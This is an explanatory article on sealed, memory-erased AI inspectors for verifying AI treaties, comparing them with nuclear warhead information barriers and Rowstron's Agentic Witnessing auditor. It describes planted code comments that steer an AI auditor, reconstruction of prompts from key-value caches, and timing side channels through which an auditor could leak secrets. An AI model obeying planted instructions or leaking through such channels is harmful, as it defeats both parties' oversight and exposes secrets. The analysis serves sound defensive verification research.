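# Sealed rooms for AI inspectors, and how to prove that the inspector's memory was erased

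## What an AI inspector would remember, and why each side cares

An AI inspector is an AI system that reads the secret material of a state or company and tells a rival only whether that state or company has kept an agreement. No known treaty uses one, but researchers have proposed them, mainly for agreements about AI itself. The evidence of compliance with such agreements is in source code, training data, logs and model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), which developers have good reason to keep from competitors.

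Interest in AI inspectors comes from an old problem in arms control. States may refuse limits they cannot check, because a state that limits its own AI development while a rival continues in secret may end up worse off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features in AI chips to whistleblower programs. It also warns that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack.

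The host is the party whose secret material is inspected, and the inspecting party wants to know whether the host complied. Many papers call them the prover and the verifier. The verdict is the short, pre-agreed answer that the inspecting party receives.

Suppose two states have agreed to test every large model before release, to measure how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The inspecting party wants to know whether the host's training codebase, meaning the programs that build and test its models, runs those tests and has no switch that skips them. The host loads the codebase into a sealed computer. An AI inspector reads 100,000 tokens of it (a token is a word or piece of a word, roughly four characters of text), and a screen then shows either "compliant" or "not compliant". Because there are only two possible answers, the result carries at most one bit of information,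 but the inspector has read about 400 kilobytes of the host's most valuable text to produce it.

### What each side fears

Very little of the codebase is relevant to the question. The rest may include methods for training faster, the recipe for the training data and the design of unreleased models. Baker and colleagues say that confidential verification has to protect models, data and code, above all from theft. The host has to worry that a copy will get out while the inspector is working, or stay in the inspector's hardware afterward.

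Human inspectors pose the same danger, and a programmer who has read a clever piece of code cannot be made to forget it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose, but did not build, an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that rival states would design together and use in place of human inspectors. Joint design would give both states some reason to believe that the system is competent and has no hidden instruction to leak secrets. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises the concern that rivals who develop verification tools together may have to disclose sensitive details of the technology they already have.

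The inspecting party's obvious worry is a forged verdict. The host could present a clean codebase and train with another, or tamper with the inspector or the screen. It could also plant a comment in the code that the inspector follows as an instruction. Scher and Thiergart say that AI systems doing this work will need better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model disregard its rules. They add that a model capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy enough to do it.

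Erasure can also destroy the evidence for a verdict, which gives a dishonest host a strong reason to insist on a thorough wipe. If the verdict is "not compliant" and the machine then wipes itself, the inspecting party has no evidence for its accusation, and the host can claim that the inspector made a mistake.

The inspecting party also has secrets. A host that knew exactly which patterns the inspector looks for could rewrite its code to avoid them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which some diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests. They argue that a test works only if its subject cannot tell it from ordinary operation, and a host with the inspector's checklist would have a similar advantage. Scher and Thiergart therefore ask for a data center where neither the model's details nor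 the tests can leak and the developer cannot fake the results. In 2024 they guessed that this would take one to six years to develop.

### Arrow's paradox and the pill that erases memory

Economists described the host's problem long before AI. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) observed that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. This would not be a problem if the seller kept enforceable rights over how the information was used. Arrow thought the law could provide such rights only in part, because productive use reveals information and it is hard to say where one item of information ends and another begins. Rival states lack even this partial remedy, since there is usually no court that both will obey. Inspections raise the same problem. The inspecting party cannot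 know that the code is compliant until someone on its side has read it, and by then its side has the code.

Schlegel and Sun (2025) ask in *Conditional Recall* what would change if a player could commit to forgetting. Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Schlegel and Sun add a fictional "pill X" that erases chosen memories. Formally, a player's information sets group together the situations he cannot tell apart, and the pill merges sets that were separate. He can take the pill only once, and the other players see him take it. Afterwards he knows that he took it, but he cannot recall what he has forgotten.

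Their leading example is a spy story. An American agent in the Soviet Union wants to defect and to sell a list of the names of all US agents. The KGB will not pay for a list it has not checked, and once it has checked the list it has no reason to pay. With the pill, the sale can go as follows:

1. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds the agent in custody while it checks the names.
2. If the list is good, the agent keeps the money and leaves.
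3. If the KGB rejects the list, its officers take the pill, the agent then returns the money, and the KGB releases him.

The KGB can also require the agent to take the pill, so he cannot sell the same list again. In another example, closer to arms control, two countries each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The two then negotiate over the likely outcome of a war, with no risk that either general later exploits what he saw.

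An AI inspector has to forget after every verdict, even a favorable one, whereas the KGB in the spy's sale forgets only if it rejects the goods. The rest of the argument carries over, including Schlegel and Sun's main assumption, that forgetting is credible. They suggest enforcing it with secure hardware, but acknowledge that such hardware has known weaknesses and that software agents could keep hidden copies. They do not show how to achieve forgetting or how anyone would check it. In their model a player has a single memory and everybody watches him swallow the pill, but a computer has many memories and an observer cannot see data disappear.

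Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, go a step further and put a limit on how much secure hardware can protect. In their scheme, AI agents for an inventor and an investor bargain inside protected hardware, which deletes the session if they reach no deal. A footnote makes the guarantee conditional on the hardware being fully secure. Since real hardware is not, they suppose that the parties split the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Let *p* be the chance of catching any one provider and *C* the penalty. Colluders escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and each then gains a *k*-th share of the secret's value. Theft does not pay as long as that value stays below

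*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With three providers and a 50 percent chance of catching each one, the scheme protects secrets worth up to 21 times the penalty. If the chance is 10 percent, the limit falls to about 1.1 times the penalty. Stephenson and colleagues expect the scheme to protect quite valuable secrets under plausible parameters. That seems reasonable for commercial inventions, but a state that steals a rival's training methods may face no enforceable penalty.

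### Where the secrets sit

During the inspection, pieces of the codebase come to rest in several places, and the inspecting party's instructions usually lie beside them.

| Place | What it may hold | When the power goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Context (the text the model is working from) | The code, the inspecting party's checklist, the inspector's own notes | Lost, unless software has saved a copy |
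| Key-value cache | The model's numerical record of every token in the context | Lost from the graphics processor's memory; copies on disk remain |
| The server's main memory (RAM) | Files on their way to the processor, overflow from the cache | Lost by design |
| Logs and temporary files | Prompts, outputs, crash reports, memory that the system has moved to disk | Remain |
| Model weights | Nothing new in ordinary use; traces of the code if someone trains the inspector on it | Remain on disk |
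| Firmware (built-in software of drives, network cards and other parts) | Normally no secrets, but there is room to hide some | Remains |
| Network devices | Recent traffic and their own logs | Partly remain |

The key-value cache is much the largest of the working stores. A language model of the usual transformer type processes text in layers. In each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, which is the content they take from it. To avoid repeating this work for every new word, the software keeps all the keys and values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache as

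2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

The factor of 2 stands for keys and values. Heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Singh's main example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers. That gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes for each token. The imagined codebase's 100,000 tokens therefore take up about 33 gigabytes, about 80,000 times the size of the text.

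Newer designs need less memory. *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B uses 65,536 bytes per token, or 6.6 gigabytes for the same codebase. Only 16 of that model's 64 layers keep an ordinary key-value cache. The other 48 keep a running summary of fixed size, which the software stores separately, so an erasure procedure that covers only the key-value cache would miss it.

Nobody can read the code directly off these numbers, but an attacker can still recover text from them. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) rebuilt users' prompts from the cache of small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In their most effective attack, the attacker runs his own copy of the model. At each position, he tries one candidate token after another and keeps the one whose cache entry is closest to the stolen entry. With some advance profiling of the model, the rebuilt text matched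 the original almost perfectly, and the cache of a single layer was enough. The attack failed when the attacker had only the weights of a different model, but in an inspection each side would probably hold the inspector's weights, because each has to vet it.

In the worked example, each of the cache's 80 layers takes up about 0.4 gigabytes. A wipe that missed just one layer would erase almost 99 percent of the cache, yet the whole codebase could still be recoverable if the attack works on large models and long inputs as it did on small models and chat prompts. Theory gives some reason to expect that it would. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models turn different inputs into different internal states, and gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from those states. The model computes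 its keys and values from the same states.

According to Singh, some systems also move the cache between the graphics processor's memory, the server's RAM and solid-state disks, and others keep the cache of a shared opening passage and reuse it for later requests. Luo and colleagues say that operators almost always process, move and store caches without encryption. Some services with protected hardware place the cache outside the protected area for speed. In *KV-LTM*, Kfir and Kfir (2026) propose keeping the cache of every conversation as a personal assistant's long-term memory. They estimate that this would take 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes per user per year, compared with about 49 megabytes for plain text. They have not built the system, but it relies on saving and reloading caches, which is already established engineering. All such features would have to be switched off for an inspection, and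 both sides would need a way to confirm this.

### Containment and erasure

Containment means letting only the verdict leave the room while the inspector holds secrets. Erasure means making the inspector's stored copies of those secrets unrecoverable after the verdict.

Erasure is of little use without containment, because wiping a machine doesn't show whether a copy has already left. For a different purpose, to stop groups of chips from secretly training a model together, Scher and Thiergart work out a speed limit of one megabit per second on the links between them. At that speed, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model, take about 75 days to cross the link, while the 400 kilobytes of code take about three seconds. A slow connection can protect weights reasonably well and still leak the codebase, so containment has to be nearly absolute. It also has to cover side channels,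 which are unintended paths for information such as radio emissions, power use or the length of the pause before the verdict.

A sealed room protects both sides' secrets only until it opens and somebody takes the hardware. If the inspecting party takes the hardware home, it also takes the cache, which contains the host's code. If the hardware stays with the host, the host can search the cache for the inspecting party's checklist. Both sides therefore want the memory erased. After the machine gives its verdict, it erases its memory, and both sides check the erasure before anyone breaks the seal. They can use a proof of secure erasure, in which a device shows that known data fills its memory, but the proof applies only to the memory it covers.

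Most proposals combine a few standard tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Before the inspection, the host can hand over a hash of its codebase without revealing the code. After that, it can't swap the files unnoticed. The hash does not show that the host trained its models with that code. Both sides can also use hashes to confirm that the inspector is the version they approved.

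An air gap means that a computer has no network connection to the outside. This blocks the easiest way to get a copy out, but it does not stop radio signals or a person who carries a memory stick through the door.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents should stay hidden even from the machine's operator. This matters when one of the parties owns the equipment the inspector runs on. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted information from enclaves through side channels, for instance by timing the processor's memory accesses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

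An attestation is a statement, signed with a key inside the chip, that identifies the software the enclave has loaded. A party that trusts the chip's maker can check the signature remotely and compare the software with the version it approved. However, an attacker who extracts the key can sign false statements. Even a genuine attestation does not establish that the approved software is free of flaws or that the memory is empty afterwards.

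People or conventional software should do this check before any secret enters the machine, because the AI system inside is a poor judge of it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each one disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.445 when the prompt only claimed that the agent was in an enclave. It rose only to 0.468 when a simulated attestation confirmed the claim, and three of the ten models disclosed less than they had with the claim alone. When the attestation failed, all ten disclosed less and the average fell to 0.091.

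## Measuring nuclear warheads behind an information barrier

Arms-control laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, with nuclear warheads in place of source code. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A count of the rays at each energy, called a spectrum, can help tell a warhead from a dummy, but it can also reveal the exact mix of isotopes and other details of the design. The laboratories therefore developed information barriers, devices that measure something secret and show only a pass or fail result.

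Sastre (1988), of Brookhaven National Laboratory, described an early version of the idea in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*. He imagined an impartial inspector who may see everything but report only one bit, and whose memory of the visit is "reliably erased afterwards". He thought this totally unrealistic, so he proposed using a nearly obsolete personal computer instead. It would have no hard disk, no memory that survives a loss of power and perhaps not even a clock battery. Every measurement would take the same time, so that its length revealed nothing.

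Sastre also worked out when each country should hold the computer. The host would take it apart and check it before the measurement, because a leak of the warhead design would be immediate and irreversible. The inspecting country would take it home afterward and do the same, because it can usually tolerate learning a few days late that the host cheated. This arrangement is safe for the host only if the computer retains no data from the measurement.

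### One measurement with TRIS

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. It compares an object with a template, a stored measurement of an object of the declared type. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) states that the host has to supply the equipment because protecting the host's secrets takes priority. Under earlier missile treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors.

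TRIS has two computers in a welded steel case. The "red" computer handles the secret data. The "black" computer runs a small keypad and display, and a steel plate about a centimeter thick separates the two. They exchange signals as flashes of light through pinholes in the plate. A comparison goes roughly as follows:

1. The inspector scans the case for about ten minutes with an instrument that detects drilled holes. The scan also records the crystal pattern of the welds, which is unique to each case.
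2. The inspector types in a number, and each computer uses it to calculate a hash of its own built-in software. The results must match those from an identical machine whose software is known to be correct. If the inspector picks a new number each time, the host cannot store the right answers in advance.
3. The operator measures the background radiation with a tungsten shield in front of the detector. The software sets its energy scale by finding two known gamma-ray lines from a small thorium source inside the instrument.
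4. The operator measures the object, and the red computer reduces the spectrum to counts in 17 energy channels.
5. The red computer reads the template from a memory chip, checks its digital signature and compares the two sets of numbers.
6. The red computer sends a code number through the plate. The black computer looks up the fixed message that belongs to the code and displays it.

The comparison in step 5 uses a standard statistic, the reduced chi-square. The computer squares the difference in each channel, divides it by the variance expected there and, in effect, averages the results. The object passes if the average is below 4, so a typical channel must differ from the template by less than about twice the expected uncertainty. Sandia widened the expected uncertainty to allow for normal variation between objects of the same type. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*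 (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) counts 16 channels and describes it as remarkable that so few numbers are enough.

To make a template, the parties measure a reference object in the same way, and the red computer signs the result. It derives the signing key from two random numbers, one from each party, so neither can forge a template alone. The key is stored only in RAM, so it is lost when the power goes off. However, the two numbers could be used to recreate it, so the key is permanently lost only if at least one party destroys its number.

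### What the machines kept

The spectrum also sits in RAM. Sandia removed the backup battery from the commercial analyzer that sorts the gamma rays by energy, so that it too would lose its data when the power is off. The template has to last from one inspection to the next, so TRIS writes it to an 8-kilobyte chip that accepts data only once. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the template but does not hide its numbers, so someone has to guard the chip.

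Brookhaven built a prototype of CIVET in the early 1990s. Its detector separates gamma-ray energies much more finely than the one in TRIS. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that US government exercises used CIVET on warheads and warhead components. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a processor board whose only memory is on four removable cards. One card holds the program, and another is the working memory, which loses its contents without power. The host controls the third card, which holds the template. The inspecting party supplies the fourth, which contains check data for every word of the program, and the processor halts if a word does not match. This card also holds the data needed to unscramble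 the template, so the machine cannot use the host's secret without it.

The AVNG, which the Russian nuclear laboratory VNIIEF built with American support, checks three properties of plutonium in a sealed container without a template. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) lists them as the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material. Three pairs of red and green lamps show the results.

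One computer in the AVNG does the measuring and another runs the control panel. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) reports that the two are physically disconnected during a measurement. Once the measuring computer has its results, it deletes the data from memory, closes a relay to reconnect the two, and only then communicates with the other computer. The secret data should be gone before the results are sent, so a fault in the connection should expose little. The deletion still depends on the measuring computer's own software.

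| Device | Where the measurement sat | What could remain without power | What stopped or cleared it | Who had the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastre's 1988 concept | RAM | Nothing, by design | Loss of power | Host before the measurement, inspecting country afterward |
| CIVET prototype | Removable volatile card | Template card, which the host controls | Loss of power; a failed program check halts it | No rule in the 2001 design study |
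| TRIS | RAM | Template chip | Loss of power; no tamper-triggered wipe in the design | Host supplies it; no rule for afterward |
| AVNG | Measuring computer's memory | Possibly data in its commercial spectrometer | Deletion by software before the verdict; shutdown after a fault | Russian laboratory for the 2009 demonstration |

The AVNG's designers guarded against failures because a crash at the wrong moment could put secret data on the display. Each computer checks how fast it switches between tasks and shuts down if the speed leaves a fixed range (Modenov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005, *AVNG System Software*). *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes a similar safeguard in an American system shown to Russian visitors, a watchdog that shut the system down at any attempt to breach the barrier. The visitors could examine the equipment up close only once it was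 off.

Switching a system off erases the secret only if every part that held it loses its data without power. Los Alamos National Laboratory made this a design rule in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), which requires a system to be "unclassified at rest", meaning that no component keeps sensitive data once the power is off. Under this rule, the template chip in TRIS would have to be treated as a separate secret object. None of the design reports on TRIS, CIVET or AVNG includes a test that would show a skeptical host that the memory was empty, so the host has to rely on its earlier checks of the parts.

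### One machine to use and one to take apart

Both parties want to be the last to inspect the machine before it is used. The host wants to be sure that it contains no transmitter, and the inspecting party wants to be sure that nobody has rigged it to pass everything. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) proposes that the host present several identical machines that it has already checked. The inspecting party would then pick two at random, one to use for the measurement and one to take home and dismantle with no time limit.

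Suppose the host has rigged *r* of *n* machines. It gets away with a false measurement if the inspecting party uses a rigged machine and examines a sound one, which happens with probability

(*r* / *n*) × (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1).

With ten machines, a host that rigs one succeeds 10 percent of the time. Rigging five raises the host's chance to about 28 percent, but the inspecting party then has an even chance of taking home a rigged machine. Examining all nine unused machines would cut the host's best chance to 10 percent. These figures assume that the examiners always recognize a rigged machine.

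The method also makes erasure less important. Sastre would have sent the used machine home with the inspectors. With random selection, they instead take home an identical machine that has never held secrets. The used machine can stay with the host, which may destroy it under its own rules for classified equipment.

MacArthur and colleagues warned in 2010 that random selection is not a complete safeguard. The inspecting party must be sure that nobody has altered either machine since it was selected, which is hard if one of them is a large instrument deep inside the host's territory. Smaller modules are easier to take home, although they are also harder to keep track of.

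### Why trust in the electronics was so hard

The 2001 study of CIVET included Russian specialists, who examined the design both as guards of the secret and as people trying to steal it. They liked its simple hardware and lack of an operating system, but warned that a memory chip could be disguised as a capacitor or resistor, and that very small devices could record the measurement inside the detector. They recommended checking for voltage after the power was off, which would reveal a hidden battery. Another concern was that CIVET's software used commercial programming tools whose inner workings nobody had documented.

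The same study criticized commercial spectrometers, including the DSpec, for containing many logic and memory components that someone would have to verify. The AVNG design used a later version of the DSpec in 2005.

Joint design helped with some of this. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains that the AVNG had an open mode, which displayed the full data from unclassified plutonium samples, and a secure mode, which displayed only the lamps. The measuring computer received no information about which mode was on, so it could not be programmed to work correctly only when the full data were displayed. The same precaution would have defeated the Volkswagen software.

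At the demonstration in June 2009, the American observers had to watch recordings of the measurements in a conference room. To check that the videos were genuine, they asked by telephone for the operators to smile and wave, and supplied unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to be shown on camera. They also chose which plutonium sample was measured next. Thron and colleagues concluded that such measures add layers of confidence but generally do not make it absolute.

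Sandia also found gaps in its own design. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010), in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, note that the first TRIS had its analyzer outside the protected case and contained a programmable logic chip whose contents the software check did not cover. To include that type of chip in the check, the team had to write its own program to read the chip's configuration 304 bits at a time, in a format that changed from one address to the next. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, report that the second version was completed in 2011, ten years after the first.

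The United Kingdom and Norway began developing an information barrier from scratch in 2007, and each built a prototype to a jointly agreed design (Hoibraten, 2011). The device checks the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports tests on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. The team wrote the software twice, in a high-level language and in assembly code, to learn which would be easier to trust. The two governments call the device a research tool. Delegates from 13 other countries at their 2011 workshop widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development.

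A UK–Norway exercise in 2010 showed that inspectors also need to know about the building where the measurement takes place. Slides from the UK government (2012) list a compromise in which the host would supply and operate the equipment but accept random selection and a confirmatory inspection. The Norwegian inspectors still failed to develop a suitable inspection plan, partly because they knew too little about the building to judge whether the host could fake the measurement.

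Helguero and Hammon's more recent paper, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, still describes mutual trust in the measurement system as a major challenge. For the much more complex chips that run AI, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calls proving the absence of supply-chain attacks an unsolved problem. It proposes instead that redundant computers from different sources check one another's results.

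### Older chips and measurements without a secret

One response is to use electronics simple enough to examine completely. CIVET's processor was an 80186, a chip from the 1980s whose full layout was open to inspection. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that was also used in the Apple II home computer. They reasoned that a chip designed decades before anyone thought of using it to measure warheads is unlikely to contain a back door for that purpose.

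Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all. Hamel (2019), in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, points out that any system that captures a warhead's spectrum carries some risk of leaking it, even behind a barrier. He studied whether measuring the warhead together with other radioactive material, with shielding in between, could produce a spectrum that is not sensitive but still identifies the warhead.

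A group at Princeton University developed a different method, in which the host preloads the detectors with the complement of the expected measurement. If a genuine warhead should add 300 counts to a detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads 700. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspector sees only random noise around that number. The trade site GlobalSpec notes that the measurement effectively destroys the template, which leaves nothing to erase. However, the inspecting party may not examine the template or the detector, so it has less reason to believe the result. Researchers at MIT have tested another approach, which the trade site I-Connect007 describes as a neutron beam with a filter that physically encrypts the data.

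### How far the comparison with AI goes

Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying AI agreements through hardware would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but they count missiles, account for nuclear material and detect test explosions. Information barriers have no comparable record because laboratories have used them only in tests, exercises and demonstrations. The preparations Baker lists also include private and secure inspection methods that do not exist yet.

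TRIS reduces a warhead to 17 numbers and keeps them on an 8-kilobyte chip. The key-value cache for the imagined codebase takes up 33 gigabytes, about 4 million times the capacity of that chip. Old processors don't help here either, since the 6502 can address only 64 kilobytes of memory and the model in the same example needs five times that to cache a single token.

An information barrier also runs one fixed calculation, and experts from both sides can read every line of it. The Russian reviewers of CIVET worried about hidden code that would give a false pass when it detected a particular radioactive label on the object, and careful reading could find such code. Nobody can check an AI inspector in this way, because its behavior comes from billions of learned numbers. A comment planted in the codebase could also have the same effect as hidden code.

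Physical encryption has no simple equivalent for code, because a language model has to read the code to judge it. As a longer-term alternative, Cankaya suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why, but he would adopt them only if the technique matures.

An AI inspection could copy practices from the nuclear designs, such as fixed-length runs, physically disconnecting the link while the secret is in memory, and deleting the secret before releasing the verdict. Random selection could work for servers too, although their chips would be far harder to check than an 80186. The AI inspector's job is easier than that of TRIS in one respect, because a hash of the codebase can replace the secret template that TRIS needs between visits.

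## Agentic Witnessing: an AI auditor that answers only true, false, unsure or error

A fixed calculation like the one in an information barrier cannot answer many questions about source code, such as whether a program does what its documentation describes. Agentic Witnessing, which Antony Rowstron published in April 2026, gives such questions to a language model. The model reads the host's private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error.

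Rowstron built a prototype with three software agents. The inspecting party's agent breaks a broad question into narrow true-or-false ones and writes a conclusion at the end. The host's agent supplies the files. The AI inspector, which Rowstron calls the auditor, sits between the two and is meant to run in an enclave.

### From the ticket to the certificate

A session runs roughly as follows:

1. The host signs a ticket that sets the terms, including a one-time number for the session and the maximum number of questions.
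2. The host starts the auditor in an enclave.
3. The enclave produces an attestation, and the inspecting party compares it with the version of the auditor that both sides approved.
4. The host hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes. It may disguise the file names.
5. The inspecting party's agent asks a question. To answer it, the auditor searches the host's files and requests the ones it needs. If a file does not match its hash, the auditor aborts the session.
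6. The auditor and the host add every request and reply to a shared hash chain.
7. A filter reduces the auditor's answer to one of the four permitted words.
8. When the questions are finished, the host countersigns the last hash in the chain, and the auditor issues a signed certificate.

The auditor's program and its standing instructions are in a single 86-megabyte package, so the attestation in step 3 can cover both. The attestation also needs a fresh random number from the party that checks it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system that lacked one, so an attacker who had broken into an enclave once could have reused its old attestation and keys indefinitely.

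The hash chain in step 6 works like a sealed logbook. Each new entry is

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ),

where qᵢ is a request, aᵢ is the reply, and ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. The chain starts from the list of file hashes. If anyone alters an early reply, every later hash changes and the signatures no longer match.

The host can see which files the auditor asks for, so it may guess what the inspecting party is looking for. The list in step 4 prevents the host from then swapping in a cleaner file, but it can still leave a file out from the start or submit code that it never runs. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a related design that addresses the problem of submitting code that is never run. One enclave audits the source code while another builds the program from it. Each enclave signs the hash of the source code, so a matching pair of certificates ties the audit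 to the program that the host runs. Imamura built the auditing half on a real Intel enclave, with an ordinary Python security scanner in place of a language model.

Imamura also warns that a host could run many audits and show only the favorable certificates. This is harder in Agentic Witnessing because the inspecting party asks the questions and sees the answers as they arrive. However, the host must countersign the last hash. If it refuses, the inspecting party has its answers but no certificate to show others.

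A host could also plant a comment that tells the auditor to answer "true". Rowstron accepts that this may work, but argues that the host has to plant the text before the session starts, and that the text then becomes part of a record the host has signed. The inspecting party can also ask the auditor whether the files contain any such instructions, although the answer is unreliable if the auditor has already obeyed one. Rowstron expects contracts and courts to deal with a host that cheats, which is reasonable between companies but not between rival states.

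Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal tools. TLA+, which can explore every state a design can reach, confirmed that a host cannot feed the auditor false replies without leaving them in the signed record. Tamarin, which searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, found no way for the inspecting party or an eavesdropper to obtain the files. This kind of proof treats the files as a single item that an attacker either has or lacks, so it does not measure how much the inspecting party can learn from the answers.

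### How much the answers can reveal

That amount has a simple upper limit. One choice among *n* possible answers carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, so each of the auditor's answers carries at most two. If the ticket allows 40 questions, the answers in one session release at most

40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits.

Follow-up questions do not raise this limit. There are 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible series of answers, and each follow-up question depends only on the earlier answers and what the inspecting party already knew.

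Suppose that the files contain a random 256-bit encryption key. After one session, the inspecting party's chance of guessing the key is at most 1 in 2¹⁷⁶, which is still hopeless. But the limit grows with every session:

| Sessions | Most that the answers can release | Best possible chance of guessing a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 bits | 1 in 2¹⁷⁶ |
| 2 | 160 bits | 1 in 2⁹⁶ |
| 3 | 240 bits | 1 in 65,536 |
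| 4 | 320 bits | No protection from the limit |

Four sessions can reveal up to 320 bits, more than the whole key. Even an auditor that only answered true or false could reveal the key in seven sessions if the inspecting party asked about one bit at a time and nothing blocked the questions. Rowstron writes that query limits prevent the extraction of keys, but this holds only if the host counts questions across all sessions and across all inspecting parties that might share their answers.

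The limit protects bulk text much better. The hypothetical 400-kilobyte codebase is 3.2 million bits, so copying it out at 80 bits a session would take 40,000 sessions. Still, a single bit can be valuable if it shows whether a rival has adopted a certain training technique. Rowstron suggests that the host could approve each question in advance. This would protect the host but reveal the inspecting party's checklist to it.

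The paper *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a stricter design, a prototype that runs an openly available language model in a real enclave. Both parties sign a plan in advance that fixes the questions and the output. A short conventional program can then cut the output to one bit per run, whatever the model does. A party that thinks the model has wrongly flagged it can appeal with further evidence, and the enclave records each successful appeal in a public ledger with a summary of a few words. A language model that has seen the secrets writes that summary, so the summary would need its own limit.

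### What the delay before an answer can reveal

The 80 bits cover the content of the answers but not the time the auditor takes to give them. In Rowstron's tests, simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds. If an auditor could choose to reply at any whole second in that range, it would have 111 choices, and the delay could carry log₂(111), or about 6.8 bits, more than three times what the answer itself can carry. Over 40 questions, the delays could carry about 270 bits, enough to leak the whole key in one session.

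This is a worst case, since it would take an auditor that leaks on purpose or under the influence of planted text, and network delays would blur the signal. But even an honest auditor's response times depend on what it finds in the files. Sastre's solution for warheads was to make every measurement take the same time. Rowstron also proposes a constant response time but did not implement it.

He expects the irregular delays of an internet connection to provide some protection when the auditor consults a remote model. *Whisper Leak* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It describes an attack that infers the topic of a user's prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the model's reply. A host watching the auditor's connection might learn something about the inspecting party's questions in the same way.

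### Tests on 22 codebases

Rowstron first had the system audit its own code against a draft of his paper. The system correctly answered six simple questions, such as whether any Python file used a certain library. Six complex questions took just over an hour, during which the inspecting party's agent asked the auditor 49 narrower questions and the auditor made 712 requests for searches and files.

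At the time of an earlier self-audit, the draft described a limit on the number of questions per session, which Rowstron had not yet programmed. The system reported that the code only partially implemented the paper and listed the missing limit as one of the reasons.

He then tested 21 published codebases, each from a computer science paper. The inspecting party's agent received the paper and five questions, and the auditor had access to the code. The audits took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. They used 38 of the narrower questions on average. Seven of the 21 used more than 40, and the longest used 54, so its answers could carry at most 108 bits.

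As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a wrong paper, chosen at random from the other 20. The table shows the answer counts for both rounds.

| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
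| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
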